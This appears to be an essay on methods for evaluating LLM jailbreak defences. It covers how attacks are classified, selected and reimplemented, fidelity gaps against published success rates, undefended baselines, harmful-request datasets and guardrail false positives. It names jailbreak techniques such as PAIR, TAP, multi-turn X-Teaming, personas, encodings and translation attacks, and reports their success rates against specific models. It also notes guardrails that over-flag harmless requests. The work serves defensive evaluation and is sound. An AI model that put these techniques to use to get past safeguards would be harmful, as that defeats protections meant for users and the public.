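The manual prompts come from JailbreakHub, a collection of jailbreaks that people shared online, and are the closest thing here to a sample of real use. Prompt Guard caught all of them, so an evaluator who used only these prompts would conclude that it catches everything. It also caught every LLM-Fuzzer prompt but missed nearly all the TAP prompts, although both attacks belong to the generation-based family, so testing one attack per family is not always enough.

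X-Teaming, in which several AI agents plan and revise a conversation, succeeded more than 90% of the time against 11 of the 13 configurations, and its lowest rate was 64%. This is strong evidence that a test without multi-turn attacks can miss a serious weakness, though Llama-3-8B offered little resistance of its own. TAP, LLM-Fuzzer and X-Teaming revise their prompts during the attack, so different guardrails did not receive identical inputs from these attacks.

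The five families overlap because they use different criteria. Three are based on how the prompt was made, the implicit family on what the prompt looks like, and the multi-turn family on the length of the exchange. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the DrAttack prompts, which could make them generation-based, and people created the MultiJail dataset by hand. Moving either attack to another family would change that family's average even if the guardrail stayed the same.

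### Classifying by mechanism

*Jailbreak Foundry* reduces the overlap by giving each attack two labels. The first, search, describes how the attacker arrives at a prompt. The attacker may write a single version, sample many random versions, work through stored strategies without consulting the target, or revise the prompt after seeing the target's answers. The second, carrier, describes the form the request takes in the prompt. The prompt may reword the request, place it in a story or role, express it as code or another formal structure, disguise it so the model must reconstruct it, or mix these methods.

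Giving each attack two labels, one with four possible values and one with five, creates 20 combinations and makes gaps in the sample easy to see. The 30 attacks in the study cover only 12 of the 20. Sixteen use a single version of the prompt, and 22 rely on either a story-like context or a disguise. None combines a formal structure with revision in response to the target. A combination may be empty because nobody has tried it, because it doesn't work, or because the selection rule excluded attacks that use it. The team accepted only attacks whose papers report results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench.

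MLCommons, a consortium that develops shared AI benchmarks, wants evaluators to decide how to classify attacks before collecting them. Its earlier draft benchmark used widely known jailbreaks. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) groups the text attacks into templates, encodings and optimisation. Under the stricter rules in version 0.7 of the method, from February 2026, evaluators classify attacks by how they manipulate the model, using the same criterion throughout each level. Every attack belongs in exactly one final category, and each category has to be concrete enough to build prompts for.

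MLCommons argues that when organisations rely on informal collections, each tests a different set of attacks and has no good way to justify its coverage to an auditor. That seems right, and assigning each attack to one category prevents double counting. However, the rule is awkward for combined attacks. An encoded role-play prompt manipulates the model in two ways, so somebody has to decide which one determines its category. The consortium presents version 0.7, which covers only single-turn attacks, as groundwork for a benchmark, and lists building attacks for every branch as future work.

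For combinations, Timm and colleagues classify the parts instead. FAR.AI's list has 67 building blocks:

- 23 core strategies, which carry the harmful request, for instance inside a document for the model to complete
- 21 augmentations, such as a persona or a false claim of authority
- 17 transforms, such as an encoding or a picture of the text
- 6 follow-ups, which are fixed messages for after the model's first answer

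Each attack has one core strategy, any number of augmentations, at most one transform and possibly a follow-up. If every part fitted with every other, the number of possible attacks would be

23 · 2²¹ · 18 · 7 ≈ 6 billion

where 18 and 7 include the option of leaving out the transform or the follow-up. Many parts don't fit together, but the team still counts more than 100 million valid combinations. It drew 1,000 of them at random, and an experienced red-teamer specified another 500.

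A thousand random attacks is a reasonable number, since the precision of a random sample depends on its size and hardly at all on the size of the pool. How the team built the pool matters more. Most of the building blocks come from papers, code repositories, forums and chat servers, a few are FAR.AI's own, and they cover only fixed attacks. The team spread both samples evenly over the 23 core strategies, so each strategy gets about 43 of the random attacks. Splitting one strategy into three would roughly triple its share. The sample therefore represents the variety in FAR.AI's list rather than how often attackers use each method.

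### Keeping the attacks that work

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* describes an explicit procedure for narrowing a long list of attacks to a short one. It covers only attackers who send a single message and see only the model's text output.

1. Sort the attacks into groups of similar ones. The study has 19 attacks in five groups.
2. Give every attack in a group the same number of tries per harmful request.
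3. Run the attacks on several models without added defences. The study uses six models and 100 requests, and counts a request as a success if any try works.
4. Keep the most effective attack or attacks in each group, and drop a group that no longer works on newer models.

The table shows the results, averaged over the six models. The last column gives the success rate when the researchers sent the plain request the same number of times.

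| Group | Tries per request | Attacks kept | Success rate | Plain request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text optimised on other models | 15 | Adaptive, DSN | 59.2%, 54.8% | 30.0% |
| Instructions about output style | 5 | Refusal suppression | 49.5% | 22.7% |
| Personas | 5 | None | 38.5% for the best | 22.7% |
| Disguises | 36 | SequentialBreak | 92.5% | 34.3% |
| Prompts written by another model | 80 | ReNeLLM | 76.2% | 36.8% |

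Equal budgets within a group make the choice between its attacks fairer, because an attack with many versions would otherwise get more chances than one with a single version. Budgets still differ between groups, which can affect success rates. Sending the plain requests 80 times instead of 5 raised their average success rate from 22.7% to 36.8%, so the 92.5% for SequentialBreak and the 49.5% for refusal suppression are not directly comparable.

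Averaging over six models can also favour attacks that work on the weaker ones. ReNeLLM won its group easily, but on Claude Sonnet 4 it succeeded on only 12% of requests, while TAP, which the study dropped, succeeded on 17%. On GPT-4o, both optimised attacks that the study kept did worse than two that it rejected. For a test of newer models, I would give less weight to Vicuna and Llama 2 when choosing attacks.

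Selecting attacks by their effectiveness biases a comparison when the evaluator measures effectiveness on the systems being compared. Suppose two equally strong systems each fall to 10 out of 100 attacks, and only one attack beats both. If the evaluator keeps the 10 attacks that beat the first system, that system will fail against all 10 and the second against only one. Selecting on the second system would reverse the result.

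Luck adds a smaller bias. An attack that comes top in a short trial has probably been a little lucky, so its success rate will tend to fall in a second run. If the evaluator adds a defence before that run, the drop that would have happened anyway is wrongly attributed to the defence. Choosing attacks by their results on one half of the harmful requests and testing on the other half removes most of this effect. The unfairness in the example of the two systems remains unless the evaluator chooses attacks by their results on models outside the comparison.

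The CASCADE study selected its attacks using six models without added defences, then tested its defences on two of those models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5. The selection therefore did not favour attacks that beat a particular defence. Luck probably had little influence either, because the winners of most groups were well ahead. The bigger concern is that the procedure can keep an attack that works well on an undefended model but is easy for a filter to recognise, and discard a weaker attack that the filter would have missed.

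The researchers acknowledge that they may miss attacks aimed at specific defences. They argue, fairly, that selecting such attacks would look like cherry-picking and that testing every pair of attack and defence would take too many resources. They also tried their recommended defences on two newer models with mostly new requests, and attack success fell by 85% to 100%. This check supports the results for other models and requests, but not for other attacks, because it used the same five attacks.

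### What the published record leaves out

Researchers mostly publish attacks that work. For 21 of the 30 attacks in *Jailbreak Foundry*, the original papers report success rates of at least 80%, and only two report less than 50%. The absence of failed attacks matters little when testing a defence, unlike in medicine, where missing failed trials make treatments look better than they are. A more serious problem is that the literature omits successful attacks that are too simple for a research paper, take too much patience to test at scale, or remain secret because they still work. A sample of published attacks therefore probably understates what a skilled attacker has available.

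Some published attacks have stopped working. The original TAP paper reports a 94% success rate on GPT-4o. *Jailbreak Foundry*'s version of the attack succeeded 86% of the time on the same model but never on GPT-5.1. In the *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* tests, a well-known "developer mode" persona worked on 99% of requests with Vicuna and on none with GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. On those two models, the persona did worse than plain requests, which succeeded 7% and 5% of the time, respectively.

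Including obsolete attacks in an average makes a defence look stronger than it is. If ten attacks each succeed 20% of the time and the evaluator adds ten that never succeed, the average falls to 10%, although attackers can still do everything they could before. Some old attacks are still worth testing, because ordinary users may try them, companies still run older models, and a new model can lose protection that its predecessor had. An evaluator can report the results for these attacks separately.

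Near-duplicate attacks distort averages in a different way. Four of the papers behind the 30 *Jailbreak Foundry* attacks each supply two versions of one method. One pair makes the model work on two tasks at once, and its versions succeeded 94% and 90% of the time on GPT-5.1. Together they account for about a fifth of that model's average over all 30 attacks. Without them, the average for disguised requests on GPT-5.1 would drop from 26% to about 11%. Two versions of a method can still give different results, so giving each half the weight is better than discarding one.

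Languages other than English receive little attention. The CASCADE study included MultiJail, which translates requests into nine languages, but grouped it with disguises such as code and reversed text. The study chose SequentialBreak over MultiJail, and its final set of five attacks includes no translation attack. MultiJail succeeded on 88% of requests with Llama 3 and 95% with GPT-3.5, but failed completely on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Dropping it may be reasonable for a test of those last two models, but the study then can't show how well the defences handle other languages.

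Wang and colleagues included one language, Bengali. Prompt Guard let through every Bengali prompt, and the attack success rate stayed at 4.4% only because Llama-3-8B seldom gave harmful help. The rate could be much higher with a model that answers more readily in Bengali.

Images are another gap. *Jailbreak Foundry* and the CASCADE study cover only text attacks. Goel and colleagues also test attacks that combine text and images, but they use fewer attacks and test fewer systems than in their text track. FAR.AI's transforms include pictures of text. A defence that passes a text-only test may still fail when a user puts the same request in an image.

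### How weights change the score

Any total score depends on how much weight each family gets. If family f has success rate s_f and weight w_f, and the weights add up to 1, the total is

S = Σ w_f · s_f

If a defence's total score is a weighted sum of its scores s_i against each attack family i, moving weight δ from family a to family b changes the total by δ · (s_b − s_a). The choice of weights hardly matters if a defence performs about equally against all families, but few defences do.

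Wang and colleagues gave their nine attacks equal weight, but their published figures allow other weights to be tried. The table compares WildGuard, used to screen inputs, with GradientCuff, a guardrail that uses signals from inside the protected model. It shows attack success rates, so lower is better.

| Weighting | WildGuard | GradientCuff |
|---|---|---|
| Each attack counts equally | 14.3% | 14.8% |
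| Each family counts equally | 12.9% | 13.5% |
| Each prompt counts equally | 8.6% | 8.3% |
| Single-turn attacks only | 2.5% | 8.2% |
| Multi-turn attacks only | 55.5% | 37.9% |

The guardrails nearly tie in the first three rows, so the change of leader in the third means little. Counting every prompt equally lowers both totals because the 1,000 manual prompts, which rarely succeed, make up 40% of the test set. The last two rows show a real difference, with WildGuard much better against single-turn attacks and GradientCuff much better against multi-turn attacks. If attacks are weighted equally within each of these two groups, WildGuard does better overall when multi-turn attacks get less than about 24% of the total weight, and GradientCuff does better when they get more. Nobody has the data to determine whether that weight should be above or below 24%. However, GradientCuff also flagged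 8.3% of the ordinary instructions in one harmless test set, more than any other guardrail.

A single attack can distort a defence's average. SmoothLLM, which randomly alters characters in the prompt, had the worst average attack success rate, at 30.3%. Much of this came from ActorAttack, whose success rate rose from 22.7% without a guardrail to 89.3% with SmoothLLM. Without that attack, SmoothLLM's average would be 23.0%, slightly below the unprotected model's 23.8%.

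The same problem affects comparisons between models. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, attacks that use a formal structure succeeded 65.2% of the time on GPT-5.1 but only 2.1% on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. These attacks make up a tenth of the 30. If they made up half, the average success rate would rise from 29.5% to about 45% on GPT-5.1 and fall from 9.1% to about 6% on GPT-OSS-120B.

An evaluator should fix the weights before seeing any results and publish the success rate for every attack family, so that readers with different concerns can apply their own weights. Publishing the worst result for each defence is also useful, because attackers can choose their method. X-Teaming succeeded 96% of the time against WildGuard and 64% against GradientCuff, although the two defences' averages differed by only half a point.

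## Rebuilding a published attack and checking the copy

After choosing its attacks, an evaluator needs a working version of each one. It can replay attack prompts that the original researchers released, rerun their code, or write new code from the description in their paper. Each method tests something different, and each can produce a copy weaker than the original, which makes the defence look stronger than it is.

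### Replay, rerun and reimplementation

An evaluator replays an attack by sending the released prompts word for word to the tested system. This leaves little room for copying errors, and different evaluators can send identical inputs years apart. Chao and colleagues built the JailbreakBench archive partly because many papers withheld their prompts or code and websites for sharing jailbreaks had gone offline. The archive stores each prompt with the model's response, the judge's verdict and the attack's settings.

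A replay shows whether particular prompts still work on a system. It reveals less about the technique behind them, because the company may have blocked the exact wording. Chao and colleagues tried the most popular template from a jailbreak-sharing site. It worked on 90% of requests with Vicuna, an open model, but on none with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and they think OpenAI had probably patched it. The template also failed on every request with Meta's Llama 2, so ordinary refusal training could also explain the GPT failures, and a replay can't show which explanation is correct.

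Timm and colleagues mostly adapted published attacks instead of copying them, so that they wouldn't be testing only a patch against the published wording. They took the mechanism from each prompt and wrote a new, generic version that fits any harmful request. An evaluator can check for such a patch by running the original wording alongside several paraphrases. If only the original fails, the company has probably blocked that text.

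An adapted prompt has no published success rate, so the evaluator can't calculate a fidelity gap and has to show in some other way that the attack works. Replays also suit single messages better than conversations, because the tested model will answer differently from the one in the recording, and the attacker's next recorded message may then make no sense.

Rerunning the original code produces new attack prompts, which can fit new requests and a new target. It also tests the attack as originally implemented, including details the paper omits. The results can still differ from the published ones. Chao and colleagues ran the standard code for GCG, which searches for a string of characters to add to a request, and got slightly lower success rates than earlier papers had reported. They attribute this mainly to harder requests and a stricter judge. Code can also stop working when services it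 depends on disappear. The official code for an attack called ABJ defaults to a helper model whose provider was unavailable, so the copy in *Jailbreak Foundry* uses GPT-4o mini.

Reimplementing an attack tests whether the mechanism described in the paper is enough to produce the reported results. It is the only option when the researchers have released neither prompts nor code, and it lets the evaluator run every attack in one framework with the same logging. A working copy is good evidence for the mechanism, but if the copy fails, the evaluator has to find out whether the cause is a mistake in the copy, a gap in the paper or a change in the target.

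### How Jailbreak Foundry turns a paper into code

Reimplementation by hand is slow, and *Jailbreak Foundry* automates it. The team, from the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Tsinghua University, first published the work in February 2026 and revised it in July. It reproduced 30 attacks, 22 of them with help from the authors' code and 8 from the paper alone. The system works as follows:

1. It converts the paper to plain text and looks for an official code repository.
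2. A planner, which is a language-model agent, reads the whole paper and writes a detailed plan. The plan lists the steps of the attack, the wording of its prompts, and its parameters with their default values.
3. A second agent, the coder, turns the plan into a program for the team's shared framework and runs a short test to make sure that it works without errors.
4. A third agent, the auditor, compares the program with the plan line by line, without running it. It accepts the program only if nothing required is missing or different. Otherwise, the coder revises it and the auditor checks again, up to a fixed number of rounds.
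5. The system runs the attack under settings that match the paper, including the dataset, the target model and the attack's parameters.
6. It calculates the fidelity gap, Δ = ASR of the copy − ASR in the paper.
7. If Δ is below −10 points, the system makes one refinement pass. A longer-running agent looks for the cause of the shortfall, changes the program and repeats the test. The system keeps the new version unless it does worse than the old one.

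Writing and auditing the code takes 28 minutes on average. In a sample of 12 attacks, the agents used about 3.9 million tokens per attack, but most of these were cached tokens, which cost less than uncached ones.

The auditor checks the program mainly against the plan and uses the official code only to settle what the plan leaves open. If the planner misreads the paper, the auditor may approve a program that repeats the mistake.

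When the team rebuilt GTA, a complicated multi-turn attack, a poor plan was much worse than none. The copy succeeded on 100% of requests with the usual planner, Gemini 3 Pro, on 94% with no planner, and on 46% with Kimi K2.5 as the planner. Replacing the model behind the coder or the auditor had far less effect on the three attacks in the experiment.

The system also reads papers and repositories written by outsiders. These could contain hidden instructions meant to influence the agents, and the team lists protection against this as future work.

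### What papers leave out

To measure how much the official code helps, the team rebuilt five attacks twice, once from the paper alone and once with the code as well. The average success rate was 66.5% from the paper alone and 86.3% with the code, while the original papers reported an average of 77.0%. The table shows the results for each attack. Each figure in the third column is the rate with code minus the gain the team reports.

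| Attack | Published rate | Copy from the paper alone | Copy with the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| EquaCode | 87.1% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| ABJ | 82.1% | 81.8% | 87.0% |
| SATA-MLM | 68.0% | 53.2% | 88.0% |
| SATA-ELP | 48.0% | 54.3% | 64.4% |
| GTA | 100% | 51.4% | 100% |

(The individual gains average 20.8 points, while the two overall averages differ by 19.8. The paper doesn't reconcile them.)

Using the code raised the success rate of every copy, but for EquaCode, ABJ and SATA-ELP, the copy made from the paper alone came closer to the published rate. Only GTA and SATA-MLM fell well short of the published rate without the code, and SATA-MLM exceeded it by 20 points with the code. Five attacks are too few for a general estimate, but they suggest that the paper may be enough to reproduce a simple attack, while an attack with many components can lose half its effectiveness without the code.

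According to the team, the code mostly settled low-level choices, such as default settings, and did not add new mechanisms. For example, the official code for an attack called ReNeLLM draws a new temperature (which controls the randomness of a model's output) for every call, but the copy always uses 0.5. Other missing details include the exact format a helper model's answer must take and the amount of background text in a role-play.

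The number of tries can greatly affect an attack's success rate. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, a rewriting attack on Vicuna succeeded on 64% of requests when it could run five separate searches and on 16% when it could run only one. Another attack's success rate rose from 32% to 66% when the researchers allowed five answers per request instead of one. If a paper doesn't state how often the attack retries and when it stops, a reader who guesses wrong can easily build a copy with half or twice the published success rate.

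Differences in message format can also make a copy inaccurate. Chat models receive text in separate fields, such as the system prompt and the user's message, and software from different companies fills these fields differently. Jailbreak Foundry suggests that this kind of problem may have affected ISA, the copy with the largest shortfall. ISA stayed 16 points below its published rate even after refinement, although its core logic already matched the official code. Other possible causes include the default limit on answer length, the instructions to the judge and the way one step of the attack passes its text to the next.

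For three of the 30 attacks, the team couldn't match the original judge either, because the original researchers used human judges. The team substituted GPT-4o, so the fidelity gaps for those attacks combine any error in the copy with any difference between how GPT-4o and the human judges score responses.

Even a complete description of an attack covers only the settings its authors chose to report, and other settings can give very different success rates. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) ran PAIR, in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a prompt for another, against the open model Mistral-7B. They tested nine configurations, combining three instruction templates with one, two or three rounds of rewriting, and success rates ranged from 17% to 69%. For an attack that teaches the model an invented code, success rates ranged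 from 0% to 81% across 36 configurations.

Maple and colleagues summarise the spread as

VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

where VSM stands for variant sensitivity measure. A value of 0 means that all configurations work equally well, and a value near 1 means that only one or a few work. It was 0.425 for PAIR on Mistral-7B and 0.803 for the invented code. The second figure means that the best configuration succeeded about five times as often as the average one. Original authors tend to publish the best rate, so an evaluator who gets the settings slightly wrong will usually fall short of it. The measure does depend on which configurations the researchers include, since adding useless ones raises it.

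### How much the fidelity gap shows

The average fidelity gap over the 30 attacks in *Jailbreak Foundry* is +0.26 points, but the individual gaps range from −16 to +20. The average is close to zero because positive and negative gaps cancel out, so it doesn't show how accurate each copy is. Fourteen copies did better than the original, fourteen did worse, and two matched the published rate exactly.

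The mean absolute gap, which ignores the direction of each error, is a better summary. The paper reports it as 5.7 points, but the rates in its main table give 5.9 because three of the printed gaps don't match the printed rates. The table lists gaps of +1.2 for QueryAttack, −2.2 for RTS-Attack and −6.3 for TrojFill, but the differences between the rates are +1.8, −4.2 and −9.5. Based on the rates, 18 of the 30 copies are within 5 points of the original and six are off by more than 10. This is a good result for automated work that takes half an hour per attack, though less impressive than the +0.26 figure makes it look.

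Splitting the attacks into groups shows how the errors cancel out.

| Group | Attacks | Mean gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| Copy made with the official code | 22 | +2.0 |
| Copy made from the paper alone | 8 | −4.5 |
| Published rate of at least 90% | 15 | −3.2 |
| Published rate below 90% | 15 | +3.7 |

Six of the eight attacks without code also have published rates of at least 90%, so it is unclear how much of the −4.5 comes from the missing code. Rates near 100% can fall much further than they can rise. The highest published rates are also probably partly due to luck, which may contribute to the −4.5.

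#### Chance and one-sided refinement

Chance affects individual gaps as well. Suppose an attack really succeeds on 80% of requests, and the original authors and the evaluator each test it on 50. Each measured rate then has a standard error of

√(0.8 · 0.2 / 50) ≈ 5.7 points

and the difference between two independent measurements has a standard error of about 8. A perfect copy would fall more than 10 points short roughly one time in ten, and it would overshoot by that much equally often. Using the same requests as the original authors reduces this noise but doesn't remove it, because most models answer with some randomness.

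The refinement rule retries any copy that falls more than 10 points short and keeps whichever version succeeds more often, but it leaves copies that overshoot unchanged, however large the error. The paper reports that refinement shrank the average gap for six attacks from −16.2 to −7.6 points, although the final rates in its main table give −5.7 for the second figure. Without refinement, the average gap over all 30 attacks would have been between −1.5 and −1.8 points, depending on which figure is right.

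The one-sided rule makes some sense for testing a defence, because a copy that is too weak misses holes that a strong one reveals. It is harder to justify as a way of measuring fidelity. Four copies (SATA-MLM, SATA-ELP, JailExpert and ReNeLLM) overshot the published results by more than 10 points, and a neutral procedure would have included checking those for mistakes too.

The team's experiment with its three agents has a similar problem, because the team treats a lower success rate as a sign of a worse copy. The published success rate for ReNeLLM is 58.9%. The complete system's copy reached 72.4%, while a copy made without a planner reached 58.0%. The team counts this as a loss of 14.4 points, but the copy made without a planner was within 0.9 points of the published rate.

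#### Copies that beat the original

A copy may have a higher success rate than the original attack because its judge is more lenient. An evaluator should rule this out first, since the extra successes may not be real. The copy may also have a feature that the original lacked. To explain its higher rates, the team mentions retries that reduce invalid answers and early refusals. Extra retries make the attack different and stronger, even if the prompts are the same.

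A rebuilt attack that differs from the published one can still show that a defence has failed, if it gets the defended system to give harmful help. But the evaluator can't claim that the published attack defeats the defence, or compare the result with earlier tests of the original. It would be more accurate to report the rebuilt attack as a variant.

#### Equal rates, different attacks

Two different attacks can also have the same success rate. Maple and colleagues tested two PAIR templates, one based on role-play and the other on logical argument, which succeeded on 53% and 55% of requests after three rounds. A copy that used the wrong template would have a fidelity gap of only 2 points. After one round, the templates had succeeded on 19 and 17 of the 100 requests, and the published totals imply that they shared at most 12 of those successes. The mix-up would therefore show up in a comparison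 of which requests succeeded, but not in a comparison of success rates.

High success rates are especially uninformative for checking a copy. GTA's published rate and its copy's rate are both 100%, but a copy that skipped half the steps could also reach 100% if the target was weak enough.

The appendix to *Jailbreak Foundry* acknowledges this and describes further checks. For an attack that rewords a request up to 20 times until the target complies, the team ran the original and the copy on three requests. Both succeeded on the same two and failed on the third. The original needed one try for each success, while the copy needed one try for the first and three for the other. For QueryAttack, which turns a request into a formal structure, all 50 prompts the team analysed had the intended structure.

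The team also compared four copies by hand with the official code. It gave each copy up to 2 points on each of eight criteria, including the core steps, prompts, parameters and search limits. To pass, a copy needed at least 1 point on each of the first seven criteria and no additions that changed its behaviour.

| Attack | Score out of 16 | Gap in points | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | 16 | +0.4 | Two grammar corrections |
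| TrojFill | 15 | −9.5 | Unused fallback code |
| ReNeLLM | 13 | +13.5 | Fixed temperature, some record-keeping, unused fallback code |
| ABJ | 12 | +4.9 | Another helper model, unused fallback code, a different success rule under non-default settings |

All four passed, which is better evidence of fidelity than their success rates. The two measures are only loosely related, since TrojFill scored 15 out of 16 but its success rate fell short by more than 9 points. But the audit covers only four attacks, and the team checked its own work. It leaves out SATA-MLM and ISA, the copies with the largest errors in each direction, and all eight attacks without official code, where a misreading of the paper is most likely and hardest to detect.

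#### Separating copying errors from other changes

A published rate may be out of date by the time somebody tries to reproduce it. Companies update the models behind their product names, and the original judge may no longer be available. Rerunning the original code today separates these changes from errors in the copy:

copy − published = (copy − rerun) + (rerun − published)

Suppose a paper reports a 90% success rate, but its own code now succeeds on only 70% of requests. A copy that also succeeds on 70% would have a fidelity gap of −20 points even though nothing is wrong with it. A gap of zero would mean the copy is 20 points stronger than the original code. When the Jailbreak Foundry agents worked with official code, they read it without running it, so the study has few direct comparisons between a copy and its original. An evaluator that has working original code should run it on at least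 a sample of requests.

### Testing the copy on an undefended target

If a copied attack fails against a defended system, the cause may be the defence, the model behind it or a mistake in the copy. Running the copy against the same model without the defence helps to show which. The two results differ greatly in the following example, which uses invented numbers.

An attack rewords a request up to 20 times and stops when the target complies. Each try has a 25% chance of success on the undefended model and a 5% chance when the defence is on. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

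1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

where p is the chance for a single try. One evaluator builds the attack correctly. Another misses the retries, perhaps because the paper mentions them only in an appendix, and sends each request once.

| | Without the defence | With the defence | Apparent reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct copy, up to 20 tries | 99.7% | 64% | 36% |
| Copy without retries | 25% | 5% | 80% |

The second evaluator would report that only 5% of attacks get through, when the real attack succeeds almost two-thirds of the time. Comparing the rates with and without the defence doesn't correct the error, because the faulty copy also exaggerates the reduction. But if the original paper reports a rate near 100% on the undefended model, a rate of 25% for the copy would show that something is wrong before anyone tests the defence.

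Results from JailbreakBench show how easily readers could misjudge a defence without this check. Chao and colleagues ran PAIR against four undefended models, then replayed the resulting prompts with different defences in place. SmoothLLM alters characters in the prompt, the perplexity filter blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability, and Erase-and-Check deletes parts of the prompt and examines what remains.

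| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Perplexity filter | Erase-and-Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 69% | 55% | 69% | 0% |
| Llama 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 71% | 5% | 17% | 2% |
| GPT-4 | 34% | 19% | 30% | 1% |

All three defences appear to stop every PAIR attack on Llama 2, but PAIR never worked on that model even without a defence. On Vicuna, the perplexity filter stopped none of the PAIR attacks. Across all four attacks in the study, 18 of the 48 results with these defences are zero. In 12 of those 18, the attack also scored zero with no defence.

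In the GPT-3.5 row, the perplexity filter seems to cut PAIR's success from 71% to 17%, although it made little or no difference on Vicuna and GPT-4, and Chao and colleagues conclude that it works only against GCG. The prompts for GPT-3.5 may have been unusual, or the hosted model may have changed before the second run. Testing with and without the defence on the same day, with the same prompts, would rule out most changes in the hosted model.

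An undefended test should also include the plain requests, because a copy can be worse than no attack. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, plain requests drew harmful help from Vicuna 24% of the time according to one judge, while an attack that translated them into rarely used languages succeeded only 6% of the time. Vicuna often treated the message as a translation exercise, and 31 of the 50 final responses reviewed simply put the request back into English. The study adapted its attacks and did not aim to match published rates, but an evaluator who used this copy to test a guardrail might credit the guardrail for the low success rate.

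The best undefended target is the tested model itself with the defence switched off. If the defence is a separate guardrail, the developer can give the evaluator access to the model without it. Nobody can switch off refusal training in the same way, so the evaluator needs another model known to comply more readily. That model should be about as capable as the tested one, because a weaker model may fail to follow an encoded or complicated prompt.

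Running the copy on the original paper's model can also help explain why it fails on a newer undefended model. If the copy works on the original model, the attack is probably obsolete, as TAP seems to be on GPT-5.1. If it fails on both, an error in the copy is the first thing to suspect.

Evaluators who can't access undefended versions of commercial models can partly check a rebuilt attack by comparing its results across several companies' models. Of the 500 combinations that an expert specified for Timm and colleagues, 385 were universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.5 and 231 against Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none were against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Broken code is an unlikely explanation for the last two results, because so many of the same combinations worked on the other models, though a formatting error could still affect only one company's interface. A combination that failed against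 all four models is harder to interpret, because these results don't show that it works on any model.

### What a reproduction record should contain

Other researchers can check a copy only if the evaluator keeps a detailed record of it. Most of the items below come from an appendix to *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that lists the minimum for repeating an evaluation. The last three follow from the problems with fidelity gaps and undefended targets. The public version of the record should leave out the prompts and code, since they are working attacks.

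- The source of the attack, including the version of the paper and any code, and whether the evaluator replayed, reran, reimplemented or adapted it.
- The exact version of the target model, its system prompt, the message format, the temperature and other generation settings, and the random seeds.
- The attack's own settings, including every default that the evaluator had to guess, any helper models and any translation software.
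- The limits on tries and separate searches, the rule for stopping, and what happened after failed calls.
- Every prompt and response in order, with separate counts of the calls to the target, the helper models and the judge.
- The judge's version, instructions and success threshold, and whether the attack used the same judge to guide its search.
- The published rate with the settings behind it, the copy's rate under matched settings, the number of requests in each test, and the gap for this attack on its own.
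- Every revision of the copy and the reason for it, including the results of discarded versions.
- The results on the undefended target for both the copy and the plain requests, with the same number of tries for each, listed request by request.

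## Harmful requests, benign controls and the scoring of responses

A rebuilt technique needs harmful requests to carry, and the choice of requests affects the result.

### Writing and vetting harmful requests

Some requests are harmful only because they state a bad purpose, so an attacker can delete the purpose and ask the ordinary question that remains. To avoid such requests, Timm and colleagues built DeepHarm, a set of 180 technical requests meant to have little or no legitimate use even when they state no purpose. A second set of 180, called Propensity, contains requests that are less technical but have an obviously harmful aim. Each set has 36 requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

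DeepHarm requests express no hostile intent, so a filter has to detect the danger from their technical content. When FAR.AI sent each request ten times without a jailbreak, Grok 4.5 gave harmful help at least once on 15 of the DeepHarm requests. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each did so on one, and Claude Fable 5 on none. No model gave harmful help on any Propensity request.

The team produced the DeepHarm requests as follows:

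1. It divided each domain into six subdomains and wrote a short description and two sample requests for each.
2. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model that the team had jailbroken, wrote 15 candidates per subdomain. In up to three rounds of revision, it removed stated intentions, filler and any wording that suggested an innocent use.
3. Three other open models rated each candidate for technical viability and potential for misuse. (Commercial models often refused to give ratings.) Team members reviewed and adjusted the candidates on which the models disagreed.
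4. The team chose six requests per subdomain.
5. Two outside experts rated each request. They judged whether it was scientifically reasonable, whether it was clearly harmful, and whether somebody could make it sound innocent without changing its content. The team revised requests that failed on any of these points.

The team checked the Propensity requests less thoroughly. It started from an existing collection for three of the domains, had a model write similar requests for the other two, and used two models to help find duplicates and requests that made no sense. It did not consult subject experts, because it considered the harm obvious.

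The experts mostly agreed about biology, cyber, and radiological and nuclear threats, but their ratings differed for chemistry and explosives. Industry, teaching and safety work use many of the materials and procedures involved in those two areas, so an expert who sees no stated intention may reasonably think of a legitimate reason for asking. If a model answers such a request, it is less clear that a defence has failed.

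Timm and colleagues offer three reassurances, one of which is that the tested models classified the requests as harmful. Four models each classified all 360 requests, and 1,439 of the 1,440 verdicts were "harmful". But the team also counted a blocked or refused classification as "harmful", and an overcautious model would give the same result. This evidence shows that the models normally refuse these requests, as a jailbreak test requires, but it doesn't settle the experts' disagreement.

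The other two reassurances are that a jailbreak has to work on at least 75% of a domain's requests to count as universal, and that half of each domain's requests come from the Propensity set. A domain has 72 requests, so a universal jailbreak has to work on at least 54. If ten of the 72 were actually harmless and the model answered all ten, the jailbreak would still have to work on 44 of the other 62, or 71%. A few doubtful requests therefore have little effect on the count of universal jailbreaks, though they could matter more for an average success rate.

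### Harmless text as a control

The table takes a comparison of guardrails by Silverstein, Golub and colleagues, in *SusFactor*, and adds two imaginary guardrails, one that blocks everything and one that blocks nothing. They work for 0DIN, a vendor that collects jailbreaks through a bug-bounty programme, and SusFactor is 0DIN's own product. The attacks are 338 prompts from the JailbreakBench archive that had worked on Vicuna or Llama 2, and the harmless requests are JailbreakBench's 100 benign controls.

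| Guardrail | Attacks missed | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks everything (imaginary) | 0% | 100% |
| WildGuard | 1.2% | 45.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 7.1% | 23.0% |
| Mistral Moderation | 7.7% | 39.0% |
| SusFactor | 12.1% | 9.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 23.7% | 4.0% |
| Blocks nothing (imaginary) | 100% | 0% |

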